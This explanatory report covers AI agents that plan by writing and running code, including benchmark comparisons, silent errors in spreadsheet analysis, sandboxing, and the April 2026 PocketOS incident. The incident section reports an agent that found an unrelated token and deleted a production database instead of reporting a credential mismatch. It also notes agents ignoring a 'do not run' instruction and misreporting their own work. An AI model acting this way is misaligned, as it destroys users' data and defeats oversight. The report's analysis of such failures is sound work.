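# Language-model agents that plan by writing and running code: the risks, and the tasks for which it is unsuitable

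## How an agent plans by writing and running code

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one short fragment (a token) at a time. On its own it can describe how to look up an invoice but can't do it. An agent is a language model that takes actions in a loop, reading the result of each before choosing the next. It acts through other software, such as a search engine, a company database or the controller of a robot arm.

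In the conventional design, developers write a fixed set of functions, called tools, and the model can only select them and supply their arguments. When an agent plans in code, the model writes its plan, or the next part of it, as a program, and the surrounding software runs that program. This often makes agents cheaper to operate and better at jobs with many linked steps. It also lets them take actions that nobody listed in advance, and take many at once before anyone looks at a result.

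The software around the model, usually called the harness, sends it the user's request and a description of the available tools. Varda and Pai explain in *Code Mode* that the model calls a tool by producing a special marker it learned in training, followed by a short message in JSON (a standard format for structured data) with the tool's name and arguments. The harness pauses the model, runs the tool and feeds the result back in as new text. The model then continues, and this cycle, called a turn, repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another call. The results accumulate in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once, so each result makes later turns longer and more expensive.

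### One task, done both ways

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) illustrates the difference with the office task of finding which members of a team spent more than their travel budget in the third quarter. The agent has three fixed tools, which list the members of a team, return a person's expenses, and return the budget for a given job level.

With JSON calls, the agent first fetches the team and reads 20 names. It then produces a message like this one:

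```json
{"name": "get_expenses", "arguments": {"user_id": "emp_123", "quarter": "Q3"}}
```

The call returns 50 to 100 expense lines for one employee. The agent repeats it for the other 19 employees, looks up the budgets, and then has to add up long columns of figures in running text, which is slow and prone to error. Many current models can issue several JSON calls in a single turn, which saves waiting time, but all the expense lines still end up in the context window.

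An agent that plans in code writes a program instead. In simplified form:

```python
limits, over = {}, []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    level = person["level"]
    if level not in limits:
        limits[level] = get_budget_by_level(level)["travel_limit"]
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3"))
    if spent > limits[level]:
        over.append((person["name"], spent, limits[level]))
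print(over)
```

The line that begins with `for` starts a loop, so Python repeats the indented lines for every member of the team. The last `if` adds a person to the list only if they spent more than their limit. The tools are the same three as before, but their results now go to the program. The model reads only what the last line prints, which in Anthropic's example is two or three names.

Anthropic reports that this method cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, on a set of complex research tasks. Accuracy on a test of internal knowledge retrieval rose less, from 25.6% to 28.5%. Both results come from Anthropic's tests of its own product.

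### Whole programs, code actions and software as a product

The phrase "the agent writes code" covers three different activities, and it is easy to run them together.

An agent can write its whole plan as one program. The model must specify every branch and stopping rule before the program starts, and it gets no results until the program ends. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary step-by-step tool calls, using three OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation. The agents used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Their tasks were spread over 10 MCP servers (programs that each offer a set of tools). The agents that wrote programs finished most tasks in one or two runs, while the step-by-step agents often needed dozens of turns. The quality of the results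 was similar in most settings.

The programs did worse than step-by-step agents on some tasks that involved three servers, typically because the model had left out a condition that the task needed. A step-by-step agent could recover from the same mistake because it read each result and tried again. Step-by-step agents also did better when the task required judging what was relevant, or when the number of attempts couldn't be set in advance.

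Alternatively, the agent can write a little code, read the output, and write some more. A code action is one piece of model-written code run in one turn of the agent's loop. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system called CodeAct around this idea. They criticised earlier systems that wrote programs for robots and game characters because those systems struggled to adjust to new observations. CodeAct returns the output of each piece of code to the model, including any error messages, so the agent can correct its mistakes on the next turn. The difference between code actions and whole-program planning is one of degree and depends on how much the agent does before the model reads the results, because a model can put its entire plan into a single code action.

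Code can also be the product that a user asks for, such as a website or a bug fix. Coding agents usually write this kind of code and take code actions as well, because they run commands to search files and try out tests. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, separated the two. They took two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and replaced all their usual tools for reading and editing files with a single function that runs code. The share of tasks solved changed by less than three percentage points, both on computation tasks and on repairs to existing software. In three of the four combinations of agent and task type, the code-only version cost less than the cheapest alternative or about the same. In the fourth, Claude Code's repairs, it cost 14.4% more, though that difference could be due to chance. Without an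 editing tool, the agent had to write a Python script for every change to a file. Acting through code instead of fixed tools therefore made little difference to the quality of the software that the agents delivered.

### What the comparisons measured

The best-known evidence for planning in code is the CodeAct experiment. Wang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing, most of which required several calls to several tools. They gave 17 language models the same tools and varied only whether the models wrote their actions as Python code, JSON or plain text. The models saw no worked examples. Each model had at most 10 turns per task, and on each turn it could act or propose an answer, which had to match the correct solution exactly.

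The best model, a preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text. It took an average of 5.5 turns with code, 7.6 with JSON and 7.7 with text. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, counting two ties, in one of which all three formats scored zero. Most of the open models solved very few of the tasks in any format.

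In a second experiment, the same researchers used tasks that needed just one tool call, so loops and conditions were of no use. The same GPT-4 preview did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%) on these tasks. Code's advantage on the harder tasks therefore probably came from combining calls, not from Python being a better format in general.

Those models are now old, and the results of newer comparisons are more mixed. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026 on 309 items from BFCL v4, a standard benchmark for tool use. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of them, with gains of up to 10.6 percentage points for two models of the GPT-5.6 family. However, the average over all 14 models slightly favours JSON, 78.6% to 77.0%, because three OpenAI models kept writing the two characters `\n` instead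 of an actual line break, so Python rejected any program longer than one line. Among the other 11 models, code averages 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

The functions in this benchmark only returned their own arguments, so Patel and colleagues measured whether a model writes the right calls, not whether it completes a task. The instructions for using code also take up a fixed amount of text, so in a test of independent calls, code saved tokens only when a task needed about 26 or more calls.

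Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, ran a test closer to real work. He built a simulated company with 42 tools for functions such as billing, support and staff records, and checked success by inspecting the state of the simulated systems after each of 119 tasks. With up to three program runs per task, code raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 85.7% to 99.2%, and that of Nemotron-3-Nano from 36.1% to 55.5%. For a third model, Gemma-4-26B, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Token use fell by 70% to 90%. These are small open models and the tasks come from only 21 templates, so the exact numbers are only a rough guide.

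The travel-budget program contains the expression `item["amount"]`, which the model has to write before it has read any expense records, so it needs to know in advance what the tool will return. When Rai removed the descriptions of each tool's output, Gemma's success rate with code fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%. Both models then did worse with code than with ordinary tool calls. Qwen's success rate hardly changed. A capable model can apparently guess or recover, but a weaker one that plans several steps ahead on a wrong assumption fails at every step.

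There is less evidence for the newest models. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 700 simulated robot tasks. It succeeded in 71.7% with code and 63.1% with tool calls. Measured gains from code for current commercial models range from zero to about 11 percentage points, well below the roughly 20 points in the CodeAct result, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

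### Code Mode and programmatic tool calling

Several companies now sell or publish versions of this design. Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for websites, calls its version Code Mode. Its software converts the descriptions of the connected MCP tools into a library of functions in TypeScript, a common programming language. The model gets a single tool, which runs code that calls those functions. Varda and Pai suggest this works because models' training data contains enormous amounts of real code but only a small, contrived set of tool calls.

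The code runs in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, network addresses and resources the code can reach. Cloudflare's sandbox is a stripped-down JavaScript runtime that starts in a few milliseconds, so the system can create a new one for each piece of code and discard it afterwards. The code inside cannot access the internet and can call only the functions for the connected tools. Each call goes to the harness, which stores the access keys and adds them to the request, so the code never handles a key that it could leak.

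A later version, which Carey describes in *Code Mode*, is a server that gives an agent access to Cloudflare's entire programming interface, more than 2,500 operations, through two tools. With `search()`, the agent writes code to search the documentation for the operations it needs, and with `execute()` it writes code to call them. The description of the two tools takes up about 1,000 tokens. Cloudflare calculates that describing every operation as a separate tool would take 1.17 million, more than fits in most models' context windows.

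Anthropic has published two related designs. In its post on code execution with MCP, the tools appear to the agent as files in a folder, and the agent opens only the files it needs. Anthropic says that this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. This widely repeated figure comes from a single example, in which an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales record. Most of the saving comes from not loading thousands of unused tool descriptions, so an agent with ten tools would save far less. The average saving of 37% that Anthropic reports for research tasks is a better guide to ordinary work, though both figures are the company's own.

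Programmatic tool calling, the feature behind the travel-budget example, lets a program call the developer's existing tools. The program runs in Anthropic's sandbox and pauses whenever it needs a result from one of the developer's systems. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers choose which tools a program may call by setting the `allowed_callers` field in each tool's definition. A developer can therefore let programs call the expense lookup but not the payment function. OpenAI introduced a feature with the same name alongside GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to *Programmatic Tool Calling* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's version has the model write JavaScript, which runs in an isolated environment.

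Vendors recommend the method for only some tasks. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* guide advises developers to use it where code can filter or combine several results, or where the flow of data from one call to the next is predictable. The guide recommends direct tool calls for adaptive searches, where each result should influence the next decision, and, by default, for actions that change records or need approval. Anthropic sees less benefit for single calls, quick lookups, and tasks where the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

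Planning in code only makes sense for a task that a program could plausibly carry out, such as adding up expenses. A program can collect complaints, but it could not plausibly decide whether one deserves an apology. Planning by agents is still most mature in software work, where programmers can run the result and see whether it works, a check that many other fields lack.

### Four properties that bring both the benefit and the risk

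Planning in code mainly adds four things: an open-ended set of possible actions, many actions per turn, intermediate results that the model never sees, and access to whatever the running process can reach. Each is a reason to use the method and can also cause harm.

With fixed tools, a developer can read the list of tools and know everything the agent might do. An agent with the three travel-budget tools, for example, can look up expenses but cannot alter them. A general Python environment offers thousands of functions, which lets an agent answer questions that no developer foresaw but also means that no one can list its possible actions beforehand. Code Mode is narrower, because programs can call only the connected tools. But in Carey's version those include operations that change a website's security settings. Because they all pass through `execute()`, a person has to read the program,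 not just the tool's name, to know what the agent is about to do.

The number of actions per turn matters when code has side effects, which are changes outside the program itself, such as a deleted file, a sent message or a payment. The travel-budget program has none, so an error in its condition would at worst produce a wrong list. If the same loop also emailed a warning to everyone over the limit, a reversed comparison sign would send warnings to all the employees who had stayed within their budgets, and the model would see no results until the last email had gone out. An agent that sends one email per turn can make the same mistake, but it has a chance to stop after the first email.

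Writing code can also help an agent make many calls at once. Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out JSON calls when a task required more than about 70 of them at once, but with code it still made all of them at 100. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such limit with either method. A loop can repeat a call many times without leaving any out, but this helps only if the loop is correct.

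Keeping intermediate results away from the model saves most of the tokens and can also protect privacy. Anthropic describes a harness that replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, so that customer details move from a spreadsheet to a sales system without passing through the model. However, the model cannot notice errors in data it does not read. If a hotel bill appears twice in the expense records, or if one employee filed in yen, the program adds up the amounts regardless and prints a name with no sign of the error. A model reading the raw lines might have caught the problem, but it might also have missed it among 2,000 lines. The choice is between two kinds of error, and which one is worse depends on how clean the data are.

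Access is the property that depends most on the developer. An ordinary program runs with the permissions of the account that started it, so it can usually open that account's files, read any passwords or keys stored there, and connect to the network. An agent that plans in code gives those permissions to whatever program the model writes next, rather than to a fixed tool that a developer wrote and could review. Tool outputs and error messages from outside may also influence what the model writes. Felendler and colleagues conclude that this design greatly increases the opportunities for attack.

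A sandbox narrows this access, but it is optional, and most of the researchers chose speed instead. Patel and colleagues ran the programs in an ordinary command shell. Rai limited the resources that a program could use but did not isolate it in a container, and Yang and colleagues switched off their agents' permission prompts and sandbox controls. This is reasonable for experiments on simulated data or disposable copies. However, it makes the favourable success rates weak evidence of how these agents would perform under the restrictions that a company would want around real customer records.

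Strict isolation also does not restrict what a program does through its connected tools. A program in Cloudflare's sandbox cannot reach the internet, but it can do anything its tools allow and repeat it in a loop. Carey notes that users select the agent's permissions when they connect it to their account. If a program runs without further approval, those permissions determine the most damage it can do through the tools.

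## Data analysis: questions about a spreadsheet

Questions about a spreadsheet suit planning in code better than most other tasks. Suppose a company keeps a file with one row for every drink its coffee machines sell, and wants a system that staff can ask about it in ordinary language. A developer using fixed tools might write functions that return the highest, lowest or average value in a column, and others that filter rows and add up their values.

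With these tools, an agent can find the most expensive drink in one call. To find the month with the highest sales of hot chocolate, it has to filter the rows and add up the prices for each of the twelve months, which takes 24 calls, and then compare the totals. It can't count last week's unique transactions, because none of the tools can detect repeated rows. The developer has to write another tool for that, and another to list the amounts of the last five sales.

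An agent that plans in code can answer the hot chocolate question with a short program that uses pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables:

```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("coffee_sales.csv")
sales["date"] = pd.to_datetime(sales["date"])
choc = sales[sales["drink"] == "Hot chocolate"]
totals = choc.groupby(choc["date"].dt.to_period("M"))["price"].sum()
print(totals.idxmax())
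```

The program loads the file, converts the text in the date column into dates, keeps the hot chocolate sales, adds up their prices by month and prints the month with the highest total. The question about unique transactions doesn't require a new tool either, because the model would write a similar program that keeps last week's rows, removes duplicates and counts what remains.

This task is also relatively safe. The program can work on a copy of the file, so a mistake can't damage the original. It needs no network connection, sends no messages and changes no records. Anyone who doubts the answer can recalculate it. Harder questions have the same advantages. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gave agents 70 questions that professionals had written about workbooks and data files from 13 fields. The code ran in a container (an isolated environment with its own files) that could reach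 only the model provider's service, because everything the agent needed was in the file.

The program may still give a wrong answer without raising an error, and it may do damage if the developer runs it without any protection.

### Wrong answers from code that runs

Suppose the coffee file contains these six rows, from a machine in London that writes the day before the month:

| Row | Date | Drink | Price (£) |
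|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02/03/2026 | Hot chocolate | 3.50 |
| 2 | 05/03/2026 | Hot chocolate | 3.50 |
| 3 | 05/03/2026 | Hot chocolate | 3.50 |
| 4 | 01/04/2026 | Hot chocolate | 4.00 |
| 5 | 04/04/2026 | Hot chocolate | 4.00 |
| 6 | 06/04/2026 | Espresso | 2.50 |

The correct answer is March, with £10.50 against £8.00 for April. The program above prints May, when the machine sold nothing. By default, pandas reads the first number in these dates as the month, so it treats the sales of 5 March as sales of 3 May. Every date in this file is valid in either order, so pandas raises no error.

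A longer file would probably contain a date such as 25/03/2026, which cannot be read with the month first, and recent versions of pandas would then usually stop with an error. But if the model's code uses the option to replace unreadable dates with blanks, the program keeps running and leaves those sales out of the monthly totals.

Rows 2 and 3 cause a different problem. They are identical, either because two customers bought the same drink that day or because the machine recorded one sale twice. If the program reads the dates correctly but removes duplicates, the answer changes again:

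| What the program does | Hot chocolate sales by month (£) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the day first, keeps all rows | March 10.50, April 8.00 | March |
| Reads the month first, keeps all rows | January 4.00, February 3.50, April 4.00, May 7.00 | May |
| Reads the day first, removes duplicates | March 7.00, April 8.00 | April |

The correct answer is March if there were two customers, but April if the machine recorded one sale twice. A transaction number would show which happened, but this file has none, so the model has to assume one or the other. The person who asked sees only the name of a month, not the assumption behind it.

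In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) call such results silent errors, meaning that the computation succeeds but its plausible output doesn't answer the question. They examined 580 runs on three data-analysis benchmarks in which DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results, scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result. That is more than a third of the 1,054 tasks it attempted. It delivered nothing on only 84. These runs used a relatively cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna raised DS-STAR's score on one of the benchmarks only from 0.48 to 0.53.

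Fixed tools can also contain silent errors. A developer who writes a tool for monthly sales might misread the dates in the same way. However, the developer writes the tool once, can test it against known totals, and can correct it for everybody. An agent that plans in code writes a new program for each question and could make the mistake each time, so two employees who ask the same question on the same day may get different answers.

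### How well agents do on realistic data

Misread dates are common in practice. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) introduces DataGovBench, a benchmark built from government data. It has 211 sets of questions, more than half of them with several parts, and its tables average about 210,000 rows. The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, got every part right in 39.3% of the sets.

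The researchers sorted that agent's mistakes by cause. In 32.4% of the wrong answers, it missed a condition not stated in the question. For example, some population tables have separate rows for men, women and the total, and a program that adds them all counts everyone twice. Another 23.2% came from errors in converting the data, including misreading day-first dates with the same pandas function as in the coffee program and leaving numbers such as "1,234,567" as text.

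Garre and colleagues tested 20 model configurations on GDP.xlsx, including newer models, and gave credit only for answers that met every criterion in a list written for each question. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, and the median pass rate was 19.3%. These figures are a poor guide to the failure rate on everyday questions, because the professionals deliberately chose work on which AI models had failed them before. The grading was also strict. One answer failed because it missed three of the nine rental agreements that the question covered, although it made no other mistake.

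The failures do show a limit of programs like the one above. When pandas loads a workbook, it keeps the cell values but drops the comments, colours and drawings. In 21 of the 70 tasks, the answer depended on such features or on the layout. One question was about an electrical cabinet whose label appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet, and the agent named a different cabinet. Other Python libraries can extract comments and images, but only if the model writes code to look for them.

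Agents also struggle when the data contain errors. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) planted missing values, impossible outliers, inconsistent formats and similar faults in clean tables, then asked ordinary questions about them. OpenAI's o4-mini, using code, answered every question correctly on the clean tables, but its performance dropped by 59% on the faulty ones.

That is an older model, but a later experiment helps explain the result. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 154 questions with the faulty table, the same table with each relevant error marked by reviewers, and a repaired table. Marking the errors made little difference, but the agents that used code did 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points better with repaired tables than with marked ones. Part of this gap may come from the markers,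 which turn a number into text that the program has to clean up. Even so, the models could evidently do the calculations, and had most trouble deciding whether to correct a bad value or leave out its row.

The evidence on finding the errors is more encouraging. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a Python tool and tables of 1,000 rows with planted problems. The models correctly answered 83.8% of the questions about the quality of the data, but only 41.9% of those about how the other columns affected an outcome, which required them to decide what to search for. Giving them precomputed statistics raised the second figure to 68.0%.

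Current models can therefore detect many data problems if asked, but people with a question about a spreadsheet usually don't ask about them. A developer can add that request automatically, so that the agent checks the data before it answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this in which the model inspected the table several times, with the rows in a different order each time, and then received explicit instructions for handling what it had found. They shuffled the rows because models reading the table directly were more likely to find errors near the end. GPT-5 Mini, for instance, found all the relevant errors 60.6% of the time when they were near the bottom and 43.9% when they were near the top. The method raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 18.5 points across five models, but it required extra model calls.

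Repairing a whole workbook is harder still for an agent. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, completed only 12% of the tasks that involved debugging a workbook.

### What the model doesn't see

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows, filters it in code and reads only five rows. As with the travel expenses, this saves tokens and protects private data, but it can hide errors.

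Five rows might show a date column, but not that a second machine, whose sales begin at row 6,000, writes its dates differently. When Hasegawa and colleagues showed models only the first ten rows of each table, the models tended to guess the values in the other rows and write programs that relied on those guesses.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.31 to 0.28 when the researchers increased the number of rows it was shown to as many as 200. The score rose to 0.36 when they replaced the rows with a summary of each column, such as a list of all its categories. Protecting privacy therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, because a good summary of a column can be shorter and more informative than a sample of complete rows. But the summary can still disclose private information if the column contains names.

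In the coffee example, two extra lines of output would be enough to reveal the errors, though the model or the user would still have to notice them. If the program printed the earliest and latest dates, it would show sales from 4 January to 4 June, which is clearly wrong for a file that covers March and April. If it printed the number of rows before and after removing duplicates, the drop from six to five would show that it had discarded a sale.

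Yan and colleagues built such checks into the software that runs the agent's code. Their system records what the agent has looked at and how completely. If the agent has listed every value in a country column and found only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects a filter for "United States" before it runs. If the agent has seen only a preview, the system allows the filter, since the value may occur further down. It also rejects some operations that run without error but rarely make sense. One agent, asked to put two top-five lists side by side, had paired every entry in one with every entry in the other, producing a table of 25 rows.

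With this system, the number of silent errors across the 1,054 tasks fell from 405 to 289. Mistakes in combining and converting data fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but mistakes in choosing data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can check whether a value exists in a column, but it is much harder to check whether the user wanted total revenue or revenue per customer.

A model can also give an answer that its program never produced. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their CodeAct agent may make up the content of a variable instead of printing it. In the coffee program, this could happen if the model left out the last line. The program would compute the totals without showing them to the model, which might name a plausible month anyway. A developer can guard against this by having the harness copy the program's output directly into the answer.

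The model's description of its own work is not a reliable check either. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an explanation that trial accounts were left out when the query that ran included them. Running the same program again only repeats the mistake, so a person who wants to verify the result needs to see the code or compare the answer with a figure from another source, such as the month's bank deposits.

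For questions that come up regularly, it makes more sense to reuse a program than to generate new code each time. Anthropic suggests that agents save working programs as functions for later use. If a person reviews the monthly sales program before the agent saves it, the company in effect has a fixed tool, and the date format only has to be settled once. Planning in code is then most useful for unexpected questions, provided that a wrong answer would do little harm or that someone will check it.

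### Running the code without protection

Many developers run model-written code on their own computer or server without a sandbox. Code written to answer even a harmless question can then cause damage. For example, a program that removes duplicates might overwrite the original file with the cleaned table. In the coffee example, one customer's purchase would disappear from the company's records, and nobody could recompute the answer from the original data.

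The software that runs the code may offer some protection, but developers can weaken it without realising. *Autonomous AI Agents* (Williams, 2025), a study for the security company NCC Group, examined smolagents, a free Hugging Face library for building agents that act through code. By default, smolagents runs the code in a restricted version of Python that can load only a few basic modules for tasks such as arithmetic, dates and text. Pandas is not among them, but developers can add it with a single setting. An example in Hugging Face's own course, which had more than 100,000 registered users, did this without a warning.

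Pandas can read and save files, which is how it loads a spreadsheet. Williams found that once a developer allowed pandas and similar libraries, model-written code could read other files on the computer and write new ones. Those files could include the agent's own program. His method did not always work, and it requires an attacker to control some of the text the model receives, which might include text in the spreadsheet.

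Williams recommends keeping the short default list and writing a specific tool for anything else the agent needs. For data analysis, that would mean giving up the library that makes planning in code useful. He also recommends running the code in a container or on a separate remote machine, with limits on files, memory and network access, and deleting the environment afterwards. This suits data analysis better, and he considers it essential for any agent in real use. Anthropic agrees that model-written code needs a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, and adds that direct tool calls avoid this extra work.

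### What a sandbox can and cannot secure

For the hot chocolate question, a sandbox can block the program's access to almost everything. The program gets a copy of one file, a few seconds of computing time and no network connection, and it returns a line of text. The developer doesn't have to read the program or predict what the model will write, because the limits apply to any program. Unless the sandbox has a flaw, which Wang and colleagues mention as a worst case, the program can do little more than waste its computing time, damage the copy or return a wrong answer.

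A sandbox can't prevent a wrong answer, though. If the program wrongly prints May and the company stocks up on cocoa for May, the loss comes from an order that a person placed outside the sandbox. Data can also leave the sandbox through the printed text. If the program prints a list of customers, the list goes to the model, however strict the other limits are.

The protection weakens further as the task grows. To include this morning's sales, the program has to connect to the company's database. To email the result to branch managers, the agent needs a way to send mail, and to order the cocoa, it needs access to the supplier's system. The developer must permit all the access that the task requires outside the sandbox, and the sandbox can't distinguish a correct use of that access from a mistaken one, such as an order for 1,000 kilograms of cocoa instead of 10.

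Developers can narrow the openings by giving the program a read-only database account, restricting email to a fixed list of addresses, and capping orders at 20 kilograms. Like the sandbox, these limits hold whatever code the model writes. But someone has to design each limit for the task, which brings back some of the work that planning in code was supposed to save. The limits also can't rule out mistakes within the permitted range, since an agent allowed to order 20 kilograms can order 20 when the shop needs two.

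Separating the calculation from the action is often safer. The program can calculate the order quantity in a closed sandbox, and a fixed tool outside the sandbox can place the order after a person has looked at the figure.

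## Software work: the deleted PocketOS database

Software work, the most established use of planning in code, has checks that a spreadsheet lacks. Suppose a car rental website charges customers for one day too many. An agent can write a test, a short program that books a car for two days and reports an error if the price is for three. The agent runs the test, reads the error, edits the pricing code and runs the test again. Unlike the wrong month in the coffee example, the wrong rental price produces an error message that the model can read.

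Mistakes in code are also easy to undo. Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, a folder in which a version control program such as Git records the full history of the files. An agent can work on a separate copy of the repository, and a programmer can look through the changed lines before adding them to the main version. If the agent deletes the wrong file, the programmer can throw the copy away.

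These protections have gaps. A test of rental prices won't reveal that the agent also broke the login page. More importantly, Git keeps a history of the code but not of the database that holds the customers' bookings. Software companies therefore tend to run their product in at least two environments. Customers use production, and developers try out changes in staging, which should have its own database so that mistakes there don't affect customers. In April 2026, an agent working in staging deleted the production database of a small company called PocketOS.

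### From a staging task to the production database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026). The company was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

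According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means a password or key differs from the one a system expects. Instead of reporting the problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk where Railway stores a database's files.

To do this, the agent needed a token, a long string of characters that serves as a password for software. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including deletion.

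The agent then sent Railway one request from the command line. Apart from the token and the address of Railway's programming interface (API), the request consisted of this instruction:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

A mutation is a request that changes something, and the text in quotation marks identifies the volume. The line doesn't indicate whether that volume belongs to staging or production. Railway's software checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume contained both the production data and its backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old.

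When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* recommends caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not describe what led to the deletion request. The main facts do not depend on the explanation, because Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), confirms that the agent found a token on the user's computer and used it to delete a production volume.

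The model's reply also quoted an instruction not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane says the instruction matches both Cursor's published instructions and his company's own rules for the project. It covered Git commands, whereas the agent sent a web request, but a broader rule might not have helped. Crane describes such instructions as "advisory, not enforcing". He cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed that case to a critical bug in the feature meant to restrain the agent.

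### What PocketOS got back

The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

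The data was recovered soon afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". In an ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, says that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the previous few months, which matches Crane's first post but not what he and Railway said later.

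The recovery was possible because Railway keeps a separate set of backups at another site in case of disasters such as fires and hardware failures. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane therefore accurately described what he could see when he said the backups were gone.

Customers had little reason to expect this. In a support thread called *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked about a volume that had disappeared on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway offered a 48-hour recovery period only for volumes that people deleted through its website.

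Reports also differ on what the agent was supposed to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes the task as infrastructure optimisation and reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Neither detail appears in Crane's post. In Business Today's version, the agent applied a vague instruction too broadly, whereas in Crane's, which Abdelwahab supports on this point, nobody had asked it to remove anything.

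By Crane's account, nobody at PocketOS decided to give the agent access to production. On its own, the agent found a token for managing web addresses, which the company didn't know could delete a database. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*, however, partly blames a decision to give the agent that access.

### Was planning in code the cause?

The request to Railway was a code action, since the model wrote a command and the harness ran it. But it was a single command, with no loop and no long chain of results that the model never read, so the deletion isn't an example of the damage an agent does by taking many actions at once.

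A fixed tool could have caused the same loss. If a developer had given the agent a `delete_volume` function with full access to the Railway account, the model could have supplied the same identifier and Railway would have deleted the same volume.

But nothing in Crane's account suggests that PocketOS had given the agent such a function. The agent reached Railway's API by combining two general abilities, searching files and sending web requests, with a token that happened to be on the computer. An agent with fixed tools that could only read and edit the project's files and display the error logs from staging might still have found the token, because reading files would be part of its job. But it could not have sent the token to Railway, so it would have had to report the mismatch or give up. In that sense, the accident depended on the agent's freedom to run any command.

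It is harder to stop an agent from running its own code in software work than in most other fields. A useful coding agent has to run tests, and a tool that runs tests will run whatever the agent has put in the test files, including a web request. The agent can therefore run its own code even if its list of tools is short and fixed. The developer therefore has to restrict what the tests can reach, for example by running them in a sandbox with no internet connection.

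Abdelwahab also recommends fixed tools, which Railway offers through an MCP server. He overstates their protection when he writes that because the tools are predefined, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". By his own account, Railway already had safer ways to delete things, and the agent bypassed them by sending a request directly to an older part of the API. Any agent with a command line and a sufficiently powerful token could do the same, whatever other tools it has. The MCP server's login method is more useful. Users log in through a browser and the server issues short-lived tokens, so no permanent token stays on the computer for an agent to find.

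### The case against Railway's design

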